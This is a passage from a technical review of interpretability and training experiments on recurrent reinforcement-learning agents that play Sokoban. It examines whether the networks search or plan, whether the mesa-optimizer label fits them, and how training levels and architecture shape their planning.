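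The main parts also developed in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. In each, an automatic method found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels, as well as both short-term and long-term channels. All four had the forward and backward extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. Although the method is imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% against the hand-made labels, five similar outcomes make it unlikely that the algorithm was an accident of one training run. All five networks had the same architecture and training levels, so the agreement doesn't show whether the architecture or the levels are responsible.

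This algorithm is a simplification of what the weights compute. The clear patterns in the kernels are averages over many pairs of channels, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the individual kernels they display don't match the ideal pattern. The averages may still describe the network's overall effect, since many channels contribute to the same route.

The researchers also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, which it sometimes does to save walking. Moving the agent one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter on harder levels, and they may contain heuristics that influence these choices.

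### Boards larger than 10×10

Testing the network on larger boards helps show whether it has learned a general way of building routes. The recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but the final fully connected layer works only with 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced that layer with a simple readout of 135 parameters. The readout predicts the next action at every square and combines these predictions using their average, maximum and the share that are positive. They fitted it on 3,000 Boxoban levels without retraining the recurrent layers.

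They then tried the network on a public collection of human-designed levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) that fit within 10×10, 38 of 203 (19%) with one dimension above 10, and 64 of 484 (13%) with both dimensions above 10. Larger levels in such a collection are often harder in other ways, so size may explain only part of the decline. The readout matched the original layer's choice on only 77.9% of moves in medium validation levels, so these results probably underestimate what the recurrent layers can do.

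The largest levels that the network solved have three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level. It solved one level from the difficult XSokoban set immediately and another only after 128 thinking steps, or 384 extra ticks. This was unusual, since most sets of levels showed no benefit beyond two to four thinking steps. One level went from solved to unsolved when the network got 32 or more steps. The network solved 87% of a set made for children and none of the 50 levels in the set named "Sokoban".

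The group's zig-zag levels are a simpler test that separates distance from difficulty. The agent pushes boxes through a winding corridor, which takes many moves but little ingenuity. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onward, no matter how many thinking steps it got. These results suggest that lengthening a hallway would interfere with planning, even though it adds steps without changing the strategy. A reader of the group's 2024 forum post had asked about this possibility.

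The network fails on large zig-zag levels because the routes it extends weaken with distance, and in the activations they fade out beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training never required routes longer than a 10×10 board allows, so the kernels are only strong enough for those distances. Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this by multiplying all the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, after which the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25.

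If each extension keeps 0.8 of the previous activation, as in the corridor example, only 0.035 of the original remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves 0.54. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so activations grow with distance, and a mistaken route might become too strong to erase.

The paper gives inconsistent accounts of its largest test. The original network solved a level that requires backtracking at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. According to the main text, scaling the network by a factor of 1.4 solved the 40×40 version. An appendix gives the successful factor as 1.2, and one of its figures shows a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop on the 40×40 board, with chaotic activations elsewhere. Some modest amount of scaling evidently works, but too much breaks the backtracking.

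The network seems to have learned a reusable method, and training seems to have tuned that method's strength to one size of board. A fully general procedure should have handled the longer zig-zags given enough ticks, and the network didn't handle them. But if it had learned only rules specific to small boards, a single multiplier shouldn't have fixed its failures. Varied layouts may have encouraged the method, but they didn't require it to work over longer distances.

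### Whether this is search

Taufeeque and colleagues have changed their view more than once on whether the network searches. In an early version of their 2024 paper, they wrote that the evidence, which was mostly behavioural, "highly suggests" an online search algorithm. By the May 2025 version, they had concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search explicitly, because they could find neither several plans at once nor a value for each. When they then analysed the weights, they found rival routes, a way to discard them and a way to choose between them.

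This makes the earlier negative results easier to understand. The group trained its direction probes to predict what the agent would eventually do, so any trace of an abandoned route counted as an error. Some of those errors did show plausible alternative routes for a box. The group trained its value probes to predict the critic's estimate of future reward. The strength of a route's activation doesn't measure reward, so there was no reason to expect these probes to detect it.

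The algorithm found in the weights may also explain why the number of positions A\* expands was a poor predictor of how much thinking time the network needed. A\* searches through arrangements of the whole board, while the network handles each box separately, so a level that makes A\* expand many positions could still be easy for the network.

The two-route level is good evidence that the network generates several plans and selects among them, as the group's definition of search requires. Whether it also evaluates the plans' predicted outcomes depends on what we count as a transition model and a value function.

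A transition model predicts the next state, and the extension kernels do a small part of this. They encode that a box pushed right moves to the next square unless a wall blocks it. However, the researchers found no unified representation of the state, and the known kernels don't produce an imagined board on which one box has moved and the others must now get around it. It is fair to call the kernels a transition model for the movement of a single box, but calling them one for the whole puzzle overstates what is known.

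The term "value function" fits less well. Path activations indicate whether a route is blocked, and the network uses them to choose between routes, but they don't encode the step penalty or the route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because routes grow at similar speeds and the shorter one connects first. To separate the effects of speed and length, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger activation because of its straight run. It chose the shorter route when the longer one had three squares left to draw and the shorter one had two.

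The procedure can still count as search even though it doesn't assign values to routes, because breadth-first search doesn't either. The network resembles a breadth-first search that runs from both ends at once, with a bias towards straight lines. It also does more than the hypothetical network that only closed off dead ends, because it can represent two workable routes and choose between them.

It's reasonable to conclude from this evidence that the network searches for routes for individual boxes. The evidence is much weaker that it also searches over the order in which to move them, which is what makes many Sokoban levels hard. The network often gets the order right, and its plans change when one box would block another. But the known kernels don't explain how it does this, and nobody has shown that it compares one order with another. It might search for routes and rely on heuristics to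 choose the order.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues called the network a mesa-optimizer in their 2024 post *Pacing Outside the Box*, before anyone had analysed its weights. One commenter asked how they knew that the network used the extra time for planning, since the time might only allow more complicated feature extraction, as if the network were deeper. The commenter also pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires internal search. Another commenter praised the network as one of the best examples, and one of the researchers replied that it was a "really good mesa-optimizer candidate" and that it remained to be seen how good.

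The analysis of the weights answers much of the first objection. During extra ticks, the network extends routes, removes blocked ones and resolves conflicts, and this changes what the agent does. The network is still repeatedly extracting convolutional features, but those features represent possible future moves, so the computation can be described as both feature extraction and planning.

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed to have settled whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Earlier work had argued that transformers optimize a linear regression internally, but they consider that hardly agentic. Their evidence is their network's planning process and its learned value function. Unlike the training reward, the value function leaves out the step penalty, a difference they call benign. In the conference slides, they still present the network as a concrete example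 of a mesa-optimizer, but describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

That qualification matters because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The network represents where the targets are and how strongly each route is active. Its preference for connecting boxes to targets and its tendency to take shorter routes are built into the kernels. It has no known internal quantity that represents "all boxes on targets" and that it uses to rank complete plans. The critic comes closest, but the researchers think it probably just counts the active squares on the planned path, and they don't report that it chooses between routes.

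The claim holds under a looser definition, because training produced a network that constructs alternatives and selects among them by a criterion that nobody specified and that differs from the reward. But a loose definition also admits very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network, also from FAR AI, that can find the path between any two points in a maze without loops. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", but of little use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue few goals. The Sokoban network handles a much harder problem, but it also has a narrow range of goals.

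Researchers could test whether the network has an objective separate from its route-building machinery. They could edit the entity channels so that an empty square registers as a target, while leaving the picture unchanged. If routes then grew towards that square and the agent delivered a box there, the target channels would be working as a goal for the rest of the network. If the edit only disrupted play, the goal would be harder to separate from the rules for reaching it, and "mesa-optimizer" would be a less useful description of the network.

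## Experiments that vary the training levels and the length of training

All five networks from the weight analysis were trained on the same 900,000 levels, so comparing them can't show whether the variety of those levels produced the route-building algorithm. Testing that requires changing the training set and checking whether planning changes with it. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 unfiltered levels and tested every network on the same new levels. They measured how many levels the networks solved, but not whether the networks formed plans.

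### Training on fewer levels

The generalization gap is the success rate on training levels minus the success rate on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, it was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). A billion steps of training on 10,000 levels would replay each level roughly 800 to 3,300 times, giving a network ample opportunity to memorize them. Even so, most of what DRC(3,3) learned carried over to new levels. It also did better than DRC(1,1) on new levels at every training-set size, and its gap grew much more slowly as the training set shrank.

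If DRC(3,3) generalizes because it looks ahead, then 10,000 levels may be enough to produce lookahead. But the two networks trained on the same levels, so the number of levels can't explain why they differ so much. DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters and does about three times as much computation.

The result also counts against the idea that having fewer parameters pushes a network towards a general procedure. If that were true, the smaller network should have had the smaller gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, though, because the smaller network also had less computation to run any procedure it learned.

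Guez and colleagues found a very similar pattern in Boxworld, a puzzle in which the agent collects coloured keys and opens boxes of matching colours until it reaches a goal. They trained agents on sets of about 800, 5,000 and 22,000 levels. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can leave the agent stuck. The result therefore extends the finding to a second puzzle with irreversible mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the pattern would also appear in puzzles where mistakes can be undone.

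### Why the smallest training set is hard to interpret

The networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those 1,000 levels. In supervised learning, by contrast, a large network can usually fit a small training set almost perfectly. Guez and colleagues attribute the worse performance to exploration. A reinforcement learning agent can only memorize solutions it has found, and a large training set helps it find them by forming a natural curriculum, with many levels slightly harder than the ones the agent can already solve.

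Suppose one level in a thousand is just barely solvable for an agent at some stage of training. The large set contains about 900 such levels, and the agent probably learns something they share by solving them. The small set contains about one, and the agent may learn little from solving it beyond that level's route.

The selection claim predicts that a network trained on a small set of levels will memorize them if memorizing is enough, and so do well on those levels but badly on new ones. The networks trained on 1,000 levels did poorly on both. If researchers decoded their activations and found no plans, the reason might be that memorized answers had made planning unnecessary, or that the agents had never become good enough at Sokoban to plan. The selection claim concerns only the first possibility.

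In one experiment, Guez and colleagues trained the same networks by imitation, to predict the moves of an expert playing the training levels, so the networks didn't have to find any solutions themselves. On small training sets, DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) made similar numbers of errors on the training data, but DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves better on new levels. So exploration isn't the only reason for its advantage. The experiment doesn't show whether either network planned, because a network could predict an expert's next move by recognizing features of the board.

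### When planning appears during training

Bush and colleagues varied the length of training instead. They saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only when given five thinking steps first.

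The decodability of the plans and the gain from thinking time rose together. Copies with poorly decodable plans gained little, and the gain became reliable only once the plans were fairly well formed. Decodability improved mostly early in training, although the scores after 50 million steps were still somewhat lower than those of the finished network.

This kind of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost everything about a network improves in the first 50 million steps, so any two measures of its ability would probably rise together. The probe score also depends on how predictable the agent is, because an agent that wanders has no settled route to decode. The count of rescued levels leaves out levels that the agent failed because of the pause. In the other group's finished network, such losses were about a third as common as rescues.

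Bush and colleagues also decoded each copy's plan after the first and last of the 15 ticks in a five-step pause. The copies whose plans improved most during the pause were also the ones that solved more levels because of it. This links the benefit of waiting to a change in the plan, which general competence wouldn't explain as easily. However, the result comes from one training run on one set of levels.

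In 50 million steps, an agent plays about 0.4 to 1.7 million episodes, so it sees each of 900,000 levels about 0.5 to 2 times on average. The number is probably near the low end, because an agent early in training fails most levels and runs into the time limit. Planning therefore developed while nearly every level was still new to the network, and a set of ten million levels would have given it much the same experience. With 10,000 levels, the agent would see each one about 40 to 170 times in the same number of steps. We expect variety to matter only in sets small enough to repeat like this.

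### Why the gain fades on medium levels

Taufeeque and colleagues followed their network for two billion steps and measured the planning effect, which they define as its success rate with eight thinking steps minus its success rate with none. Most of the effect appeared within 70 million steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Meanwhile, the network kept getting better at playing without a pause:

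| Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

One reading is that heuristics gradually replace planning on easier levels. The network might first learn to plan because planning works everywhere, and later learn faster rules for common situations. This would fit the argument that training favours work done in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest more narrowly that the network develops better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, and so becomes less short-sighted by default. In that case, the network would still be planning, but at better times.

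The gain might also have declined only because the network failed fewer medium levels as training went on. At the end of training, a pause let the network solve about a fifth of the medium levels it otherwise failed, after subtracting the levels it solved only without the pause. At 100 million steps, the network failed 52.1% of medium levels, so solving a fifth of those would have been a gain of about 10 percentage points. The gain could therefore have halved by the end with no change in how the network plans. On hard levels, the finished network still failed 57% of the time, which left plenty of room for a steady gain.

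Evidence from inside the network mostly suggests that heuristics have not replaced planning. When researchers erased the memory of the path channels in the finished network, its solve rate on medium levels fell by more than half, so it evidently still relied on stored routes after two billion steps. Repeating this erasure on copies saved at 200 million, 500 million and one billion steps would test more directly whether heuristics had been replacing planning on medium levels. If they had, the erasure should reduce the solve rate less in later copies.

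### CoinRun, Procgen and other recurrent agents

Outside Sokoban, researchers have studied the number of training levels mostly with simple video games. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI designed CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent runs past obstacles towards a coin at the far end of the level, its only reward. A numerical seed determines each level, so experimenters can choose exactly how many levels an agent trains on. With enough levels and training time, agents learned to play nearly optimally on all CoinRun levels. The levels range widely in difficulty and form a natural curriculum, as Guez and colleagues later argued for Sokoban.

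*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark, which extended the approach to 16 games. Agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and are then tested on its full range of levels, a protocol that *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls common practice. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained CoinRun agents with an LSTM memory on 500 levels and used an agent trained on unlimited levels as the gold standard. Compared with training sets of 200 or 500 levels, even the smallest Sokoban set is fairly large.

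An agent could probably generalize well in CoinRun without planning far ahead. A rule such as "jump when an obstacle is close" works on any number of levels, and a jump rarely determines what the agent can do thirty moves later. Whether training on unlimited levels favors good reactions or lookahead may therefore depend on what the levels require.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of generalization that doesn't involve lookahead. They trained several kinds of recurrent network on generated mazes and on Procgen games, including CoinRun. The agent played the same level several times and kept its memory between attempts. After a few attempts, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that it repeated each time. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state or the environment, the network soon returned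 to the loop. To measure this, they ran pairs of nearly identical episodes and tracked the distance between them, which shrank in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. They think these stable loops make the agents robust to irrelevant variation and so help them generalize.

The repetition in this setup makes loops likely, because the agent sees the same sequence of pictures each time it solves the same maze. The loops also reflect how the agent behaves after it has adapted, whereas a Sokoban agent gets one attempt at a new level. So the result doesn't show how a network finds a route the first time, but it does mean that a recurrent network's success on varied levels isn't by itself evidence that the network looks ahead.

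### Planning does not guarantee generalization

The selection claim assumes that planning helps an agent on levels it hasn't seen. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), using MuZero, which plans by explicit tree search. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, the game in which Bush and colleagues later looked for plans, and then varied how much the agents searched in new mazes.

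Searching with the learned model gave very small gains up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance dropped sharply because the model's errors accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no errors, helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But performance still levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

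Search fell short even with a perfect model because it also relies on a learned policy and value function. If these are wrong in new mazes, the search explores poor moves and misjudges the value of the states they lead to. Hamrick and colleagues also point out that if the policy and value function do generalize, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model.

MuZero certainly planned, yet it generalized poorly when trained on only a few mazes, which weakens the proposal that good generalization is a sign of planning. DRC(3,3) extends and rejects routes in the same way on every square, whereas MuZero's value function had to learn to judge whole positions. This difference in architecture may explain why DRC(3,3)'s planning transfers so well, although training on varied levels may be why it learned to plan.

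Hamrick and colleagues also doubt that Sokoban fully tests sophisticated reasoning. MuZero learned to play it reasonably well even when its searches during training were limited to two moves ahead, and searching at test time added little. These results show that an agent can play Sokoban well without a deep explicit search. They don't show that heuristics are enough, because a MuZero agent acting without search might still look ahead inside its policy network.

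### New levels and new rules

Every Sokoban level follows the same rules, so a network can build those rules into its weights during training. Training on games whose rules differ would instead encourage the ability to work out what actions do. In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on 22 puzzle games in which the player draws a path across a grid and must discover hidden rules about which paths are valid. They then tested the models on 17 games with rules that weren't in the training set.

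After training, a model with 27 billion parameters improved from 2.1 to 5.4 on a scale where 100 roughly means solving the first five levels as efficiently as people do. It solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. It also improved on games that combined familiar rules in new ways and on games with new kinds of rules. A model with 9 billion parameters didn't improve with the same training.

The gain is small, and it may not come from discovering rules. Before this training, the 27-billion-parameter model's score on another set of games rose only from 8.0 to 10.1 when the researchers gave it the rules, so it had trouble finding valid paths even with the rules stated. Separating the effect of varied rules from that of varied levels would also require training the same model on equally many levels of a single game. Language models also start with a great deal of knowledge from text, so the result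 is only weak evidence about what a small network would learn from scratch.

Ning and colleagues' method for generating levels is more directly useful for Sokoban. Their system, a step towards open-ended training, invents rules and levels automatically, then discards levels that random play, a greedy strategy or a simple heuristic can solve. It rejected 97% of candidates. With a similar filter, researchers could build a small set of Sokoban levels that require foresight and a large set that don't, then test whether the content of the levels matters more than their number.

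### What the experiments have not separated

The kind of levels used in training may matter. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) directly on the 450,000 medium levels, and after a billion steps it solved 91.5% of medium test levels. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on twice as many unfiltered levels solved 70.4% of medium levels after the same number of steps. Some of this difference comes from practising on the kind of level used in the test, and the two groups' setups differed in other ways. These solve rates don't show whether the network trained on medium levels planned more or had better heuristics.

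Difficulty also changes with the number of levels, because a larger set contains more easy levels to start from and more rare, hard ones. Irreversibility was the same in all the Sokoban experiments, since every network trained under the rule that boxes can't be pulled. Comparing Sokoban with CoinRun or Minipacman doesn't isolate its effect, because those games also differ in their rewards, their obstacles and how far ahead an agent needs to look.

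The evidence on the step penalty is slightly better. Thinking time helped the networks of Guez and colleagues and of Taufeeque and colleagues about equally, although their step penalties differed tenfold, so the size of the penalty evidently doesn't determine whether a network benefits from extra computation. Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained networks with a smaller penalty for no-ops. These networks solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, but the experiment measured how they used their time, not how well they planned.

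Without the step cost, agents would still be under pressure to hurry, because discounting alone makes a reward worth 26% less if it comes ten steps later.

### The missing experiment

Guez et al. varied the number of training levels but did not decode plans. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. decoded plans from networks trained on the full unfiltered set. None of them compared plans across training sets of different sizes. Bush et al. list the role of training factors, such as the architecture and the environment's dynamics, as a question for future work.

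The comparison would take fairly little compute, because planning appears within the first 70 million steps, or 3.5% of the longest training run. Researchers could train copies of DRC(3,3) on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 levels, with several random starting points for each. To address the exploration problem, they could first train every copy to imitate the same expert on its own levels, or add extra easy levels to the smaller sets. They would then decode plans on the same new levels, check whether the plans improve during a pause, and edit the plans to see whether the agent follows the changes. Ideally, they would compare the networks on levels that all of them solve, so that they don't mistake poor play for a lack of planning.

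If plans were equally decodable and influential after training on 1,000 levels, variety in the levels would not be necessary for planning, and the task or the architecture would be the better explanation. If plans became clearer with more levels, even among networks that solved their own training levels equally well, that would be the strongest support so far for the selection claim.

A network might also show complete routes on its training levels from the first tick but none on new levels. It would then have memorized solutions and stored them in the same map of arrows that a planner uses. Or it might build sensible routes on new levels but still fail them because it pushes the boxes in the wrong order. This would suggest that a few levels are enough to learn how to extend a route, but that learning which box to push first takes many more.

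To test the role of irreversibility, researchers could let the agent pull boxes as well as push them, so that it could undo most mistakes with some extra steps. If the network still developed long plans, irreversibility wouldn't be essential.

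## Experiments that vary the network and its computation

Researchers have varied the network far more often than the training levels. Within each of these experiments, the networks usually train on the same levels, so the variety of the levels can't explain why one does better than another. Guez and colleagues ran the first large comparison. They trained seven kinds of network on unfiltered Sokoban levels and measured how many new levels each could solve:

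| Network | Parameters | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

Three of these networks have a planning structure built in. I2A, the imagination-augmented agent of Racanière, Weber and colleagues, uses a learned model to simulate sequences of moves and passes the results to its policy. ATreeC builds a tree of predicted future states, two or three moves deep, and carries value estimates back from the ends of the branches. VIN, the value iteration network, repeatedly updates a map of values with a convolution, so the value of a goal spreads outwards from square to square.

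All three did worse than a plain convolutional network. So an agent can play well without built-in planning structure, but the comparison isn't a fair test of whether such structure helps. VIN has about a thirtieth of DRC(3,3)'s parameters, and its design suits navigation better than pushing boxes. When Guez and colleagues tested it on navigation in 32×32 grids, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3). After ten million steps, DRC(3,3) was ahead by 99% to 97%. I2A had also reached 90% on Sokoban in its original paper, where its model was trained before the agent began to learn.

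The most informative comparison is with the ResNet, a deep convolutional network whose blocks each add their output to their input. It has no memory, so it computes each move from scratch. Anokhin and colleagues cite a later ResNet from Taufeeque and colleagues that solved 97.9% of unfiltered test levels after two billion steps, compared with 99.3% for DRC(3,3). An agent evidently doesn't need memory to solve nearly all of these levels. DRC(3,3)'s clearest advantage is that it learned much faster with far fewer parameters.

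### Stacking layers and repeating them

DRC(3,3) performs nine layers of computation per move by running three different layers three times. Guez and colleagues also built DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once per move, and DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times.

DRC(1,9) did worse than DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1). It has only as many parameters as DRC(1,1), so its one set of weights probably can't do all the different jobs that DRC(3,3) divides among its layers. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels. When both were trained on medium levels, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3). After a billion steps, it solved 94% of new medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

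Repeating the same weights within a move is therefore not essential. But the comparison removes only the repeated ticks within a move. DRC(9,1) still reuses its weights from one move to the next, and its memory carries over, so it can refine a plan as it plays.

DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes of evaluation. A conventional tree search guided by DRC(1,1)'s policy solved 94% of them but took ten hours.

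Most other details of the design matter less. Without pool-and-inject, the shortcut that copies a summary of the board to every square, DRC(3,3) learned more slowly but reached the same final score. Replacing the ConvLSTM with a simpler gated unit, which has no separate cell state and half as many parameters, made little difference. This fits the later finding that the network carries most of its plan in its layers' outputs and hardly any in the cell state. Removing the gates as well as the cell state made training unstable.

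### Memory in place of depth

These networks differ in several ways at once. Anokhin and colleagues isolated memory better by training matching pairs of convolutional networks on Sokoban, one that kept its state between moves and one that didn't. Every network ran its layers once per move, with no extra ticks. The researchers also held the computation per move roughly constant, so a network with fewer layers had wider layers or more units working in parallel within each layer. They trained each network for 50 million steps. With their largest compute budget, the best networks of each depth solved the following shares of the unfiltered test levels:

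| Layers | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

In the one-layer comparison, both networks do the same amount of computation on each move, but the one with memory can continue where it left off. By its thirtieth move, it has applied thirty layers in sequence, while the network without memory starts over on each move and applies only one.

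Adding layers to the networks without memory made up most of the difference. This suggests that a Sokoban agent needs a long enough chain of computation, which can come from depth within a move or from memory across moves. Networks with memory still did better at every compute budget, at least after 50 million steps. Those without memory might catch up with longer training, as the ResNet of Guez and colleagues did, going from 14% to 96%.

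The networks with memory got worse beyond four layers, but this may not be because depth interferes with planning. At a fixed compute budget, deeper networks have narrower layers. Anokhin and colleagues also point out that their training method sends learning signals back through only a limited number of moves, which may make deep recurrent networks harder to train.

ConvLSTM units are made for memory, so removing it might handicap them unfairly. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a simpler convolutional unit, with and without a connection that fed the last layer's output back to the first layer at the next move. Networks with this connection again needed fewer layers. The benefit of memory also extended beyond box-pushing to language modelling, where a recurrent network with two layers predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with sixteen.

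Every network in the Sokoban experiment had access to the same supply of varied levels, yet success rates ranged from under 5% to nearly 99%. Variety alone therefore doesn't produce competent play, let alone planning. It might still favour lookahead among networks with enough computation to perform it, so these results don't rule out the selection claim.

### How much a board-shaped memory helps

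Guez and colleagues describe their convolutions and LSTMs as "weak but common inductive biases", meaning that they favour some solutions only slightly. This seems to understate the bias for Sokoban. Convolutions suit the game's local rules, and DRC(3,3)'s memory has room for a planned direction at every square. Someone designing a network to learn to build routes might choose a very similar architecture.

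The flat LSTM has memory and repeated computation but no board layout, so its 74% seems to support this objection. But it also has less room for information than DRC(3,3). It reduces the encoded picture from 3,200 numbers to 200 before its recurrent layers see it, and its three layers have 600 numbers of cell state in total, compared with 9,600 in DRC(3,3). Some of its failures may happen simply because it loses track of where things are.

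Guez and colleagues tested flat LSTMs on five Atari games without shrinking the images. DRC(3,3) did much better than the LSTMs on two games and about equally well on the other three. These results weaken the case that spatial memory helps in general, but the games also differ from Sokoban in how much planning they need.

Giving a network the same layout as the board isn't enough by itself either. VIN's value map has the shape of the board, but VIN was the weakest of the seven networks. The one-layer network without memory is also convolutional, and it solved almost nothing. So the layout probably makes a route-building procedure much easier to learn, but the network still needs enough sequential computation to carry it out.

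A cleaner test would shuffle the squares of every picture in the same fixed way before the network sees it. The picture would contain the same information, but neighbouring squares would no longer be next to each other. If DRC(3,3) then learned no plans, the match between its memory and the board would explain much of why it normally learns them.

### A recurrent unit with no grid

Ghugare and colleagues tested repeated computation without a grid-shaped network. Alongside their theorems on computation time, they designed a small recurrent unit made of fully connected layers, so it has no built-in notion of neighbouring squares. At each decision, its internal state $c$ starts at zero and the unit updates it $N$ times:

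$$c_{i+1} = f_i \odot c_i + (1-f_i) \odot I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is a new candidate state, $f_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Both $I_i$ and $f_i$ depend on the input and the current state. If one number in the state is 0.5, its candidate is 1 and its gate is 0.8, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Every update uses the same weights, so extra updates add computation but no parameters.

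The researchers used 31 tasks, including simulated robot manipulation, the puzzle Lights Out, and a game in which the agent picks up boxes and places them on targets. More updates usually improved performance, often up to about five. In the robot tasks, the benefit was largest when the agent had to arrange objects over many steps and small when it had to navigate.

They compared ten updates with an ordinary feedforward network of similar size and with a deep residual network. In the box game, the recurrent network had about 500,000 parameters and the residual network about 3 million. The success rates on training tasks show how much the gap varied:

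| Task | Recurrent, 10 updates | Residual | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, moved between neighbouring quarters of the board | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Four boxes, two off target | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The researchers also tested the agents on unseen tasks that take longer to solve. For example, agents that had trained with one or two boxes off target had to place all four. The recurrent network did better than the feedforward one on every task. It also beat the residual network on four of six tasks according to the main text, or four of five according to a figure caption.

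This is good evidence that repeated computation can help an agent generalize even when its memory doesn't resemble the board. Extra computation can also help when mistakes are reversible, as in Lights Out, where pressing a switch flips it and its neighbours and pressing it again restores them. Irreversible mistakes may still make foresight more valuable in Sokoban.

Better exploration could also explain these gains, since an agent that plays better collects more useful experience. To check this, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent only on the experience of an active one. In the box game, a passive agent with five updates did very well on data from an active agent with one update, although the active agent earned little reward. The one-update agent had therefore collected most of the experience needed to learn the task but couldn't make good use of it. When trained passively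 on the five-update agent's data, a one-update agent did worse than when it learned from its own play.

The kind of repetition also matters. An LSTM did slightly better than the new unit, while repeating a residual block helped much less. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that gates are important, which is consistent with the ungated DRC's unstable training.

The researchers also measured how much reward an agent would lose by temporarily using one update instead of five. In the box game, the loss was largest in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places. Sokoban agents likewise do most of their pacing at the start of a level. Neither result shows that the box-moving agent plans, because they didn't look for plans in its activations.

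### Plans in other networks

Bush and colleagues also looked for plans in networks other than DRC(3,3). They report evidence of planning in DRC agents without extra ticks, DRC agents with more ticks than usual, and a ResNet. The ResNet result is the most important for the architecture question because it suggests that a network can form plans on Sokoban without recurrence.

A ResNet can't show all the same signs of planning, however. It has no memory, so it can't improve its plan by pausing or pacing. If it forms a plan, it has to do so within a single forward pass and start again on the next move. A gain from thinking time is therefore evidence of computation that continues across steps, but the lack of a gain doesn't rule out planning within a step.

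Pauses also help DRC(1,1), but unlike with DRC(3,3), the levels that need long pauses don't have longer solutions. DRC(1,1) may plan less well and fail for more varied reasons, which would hide the connection with solution length.

Probes on the networks that Anokhin and colleagues trained suggest that even a one-layer network can form a plan. The researchers set each probe so that about 93% of its directions were correct, then measured how much of the agent's later route it recovered. The eight-layer network had a more complete plan at the start. The one-layer network narrowed the gap over the next few moves but did not quite close it. Both solved similar numbers of levels. The networks may therefore differ more in when they form a plan than in whether they form one.

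Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found evidence of lookahead in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero but didn't test for planning more broadly. The network is feedforward, so this finding supports the view that lookahead doesn't require recurrence.

Leela's network is weaker evidence about model-free learning because it learns from games in which a tree search helps choose the moves, and training pushes its policy towards the search's output. It may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating a procedure that does. The Sokoban networks received no such examples and learned only from reward.

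### Looping until the action settles

Rusch and colleagues combined several of these ideas in Looped Actor, their agent that has no memory between moves and loops until its action probabilities settle. It repeats a small transformer block up to 16 times per move. (A transformer is a network in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other part directly.)

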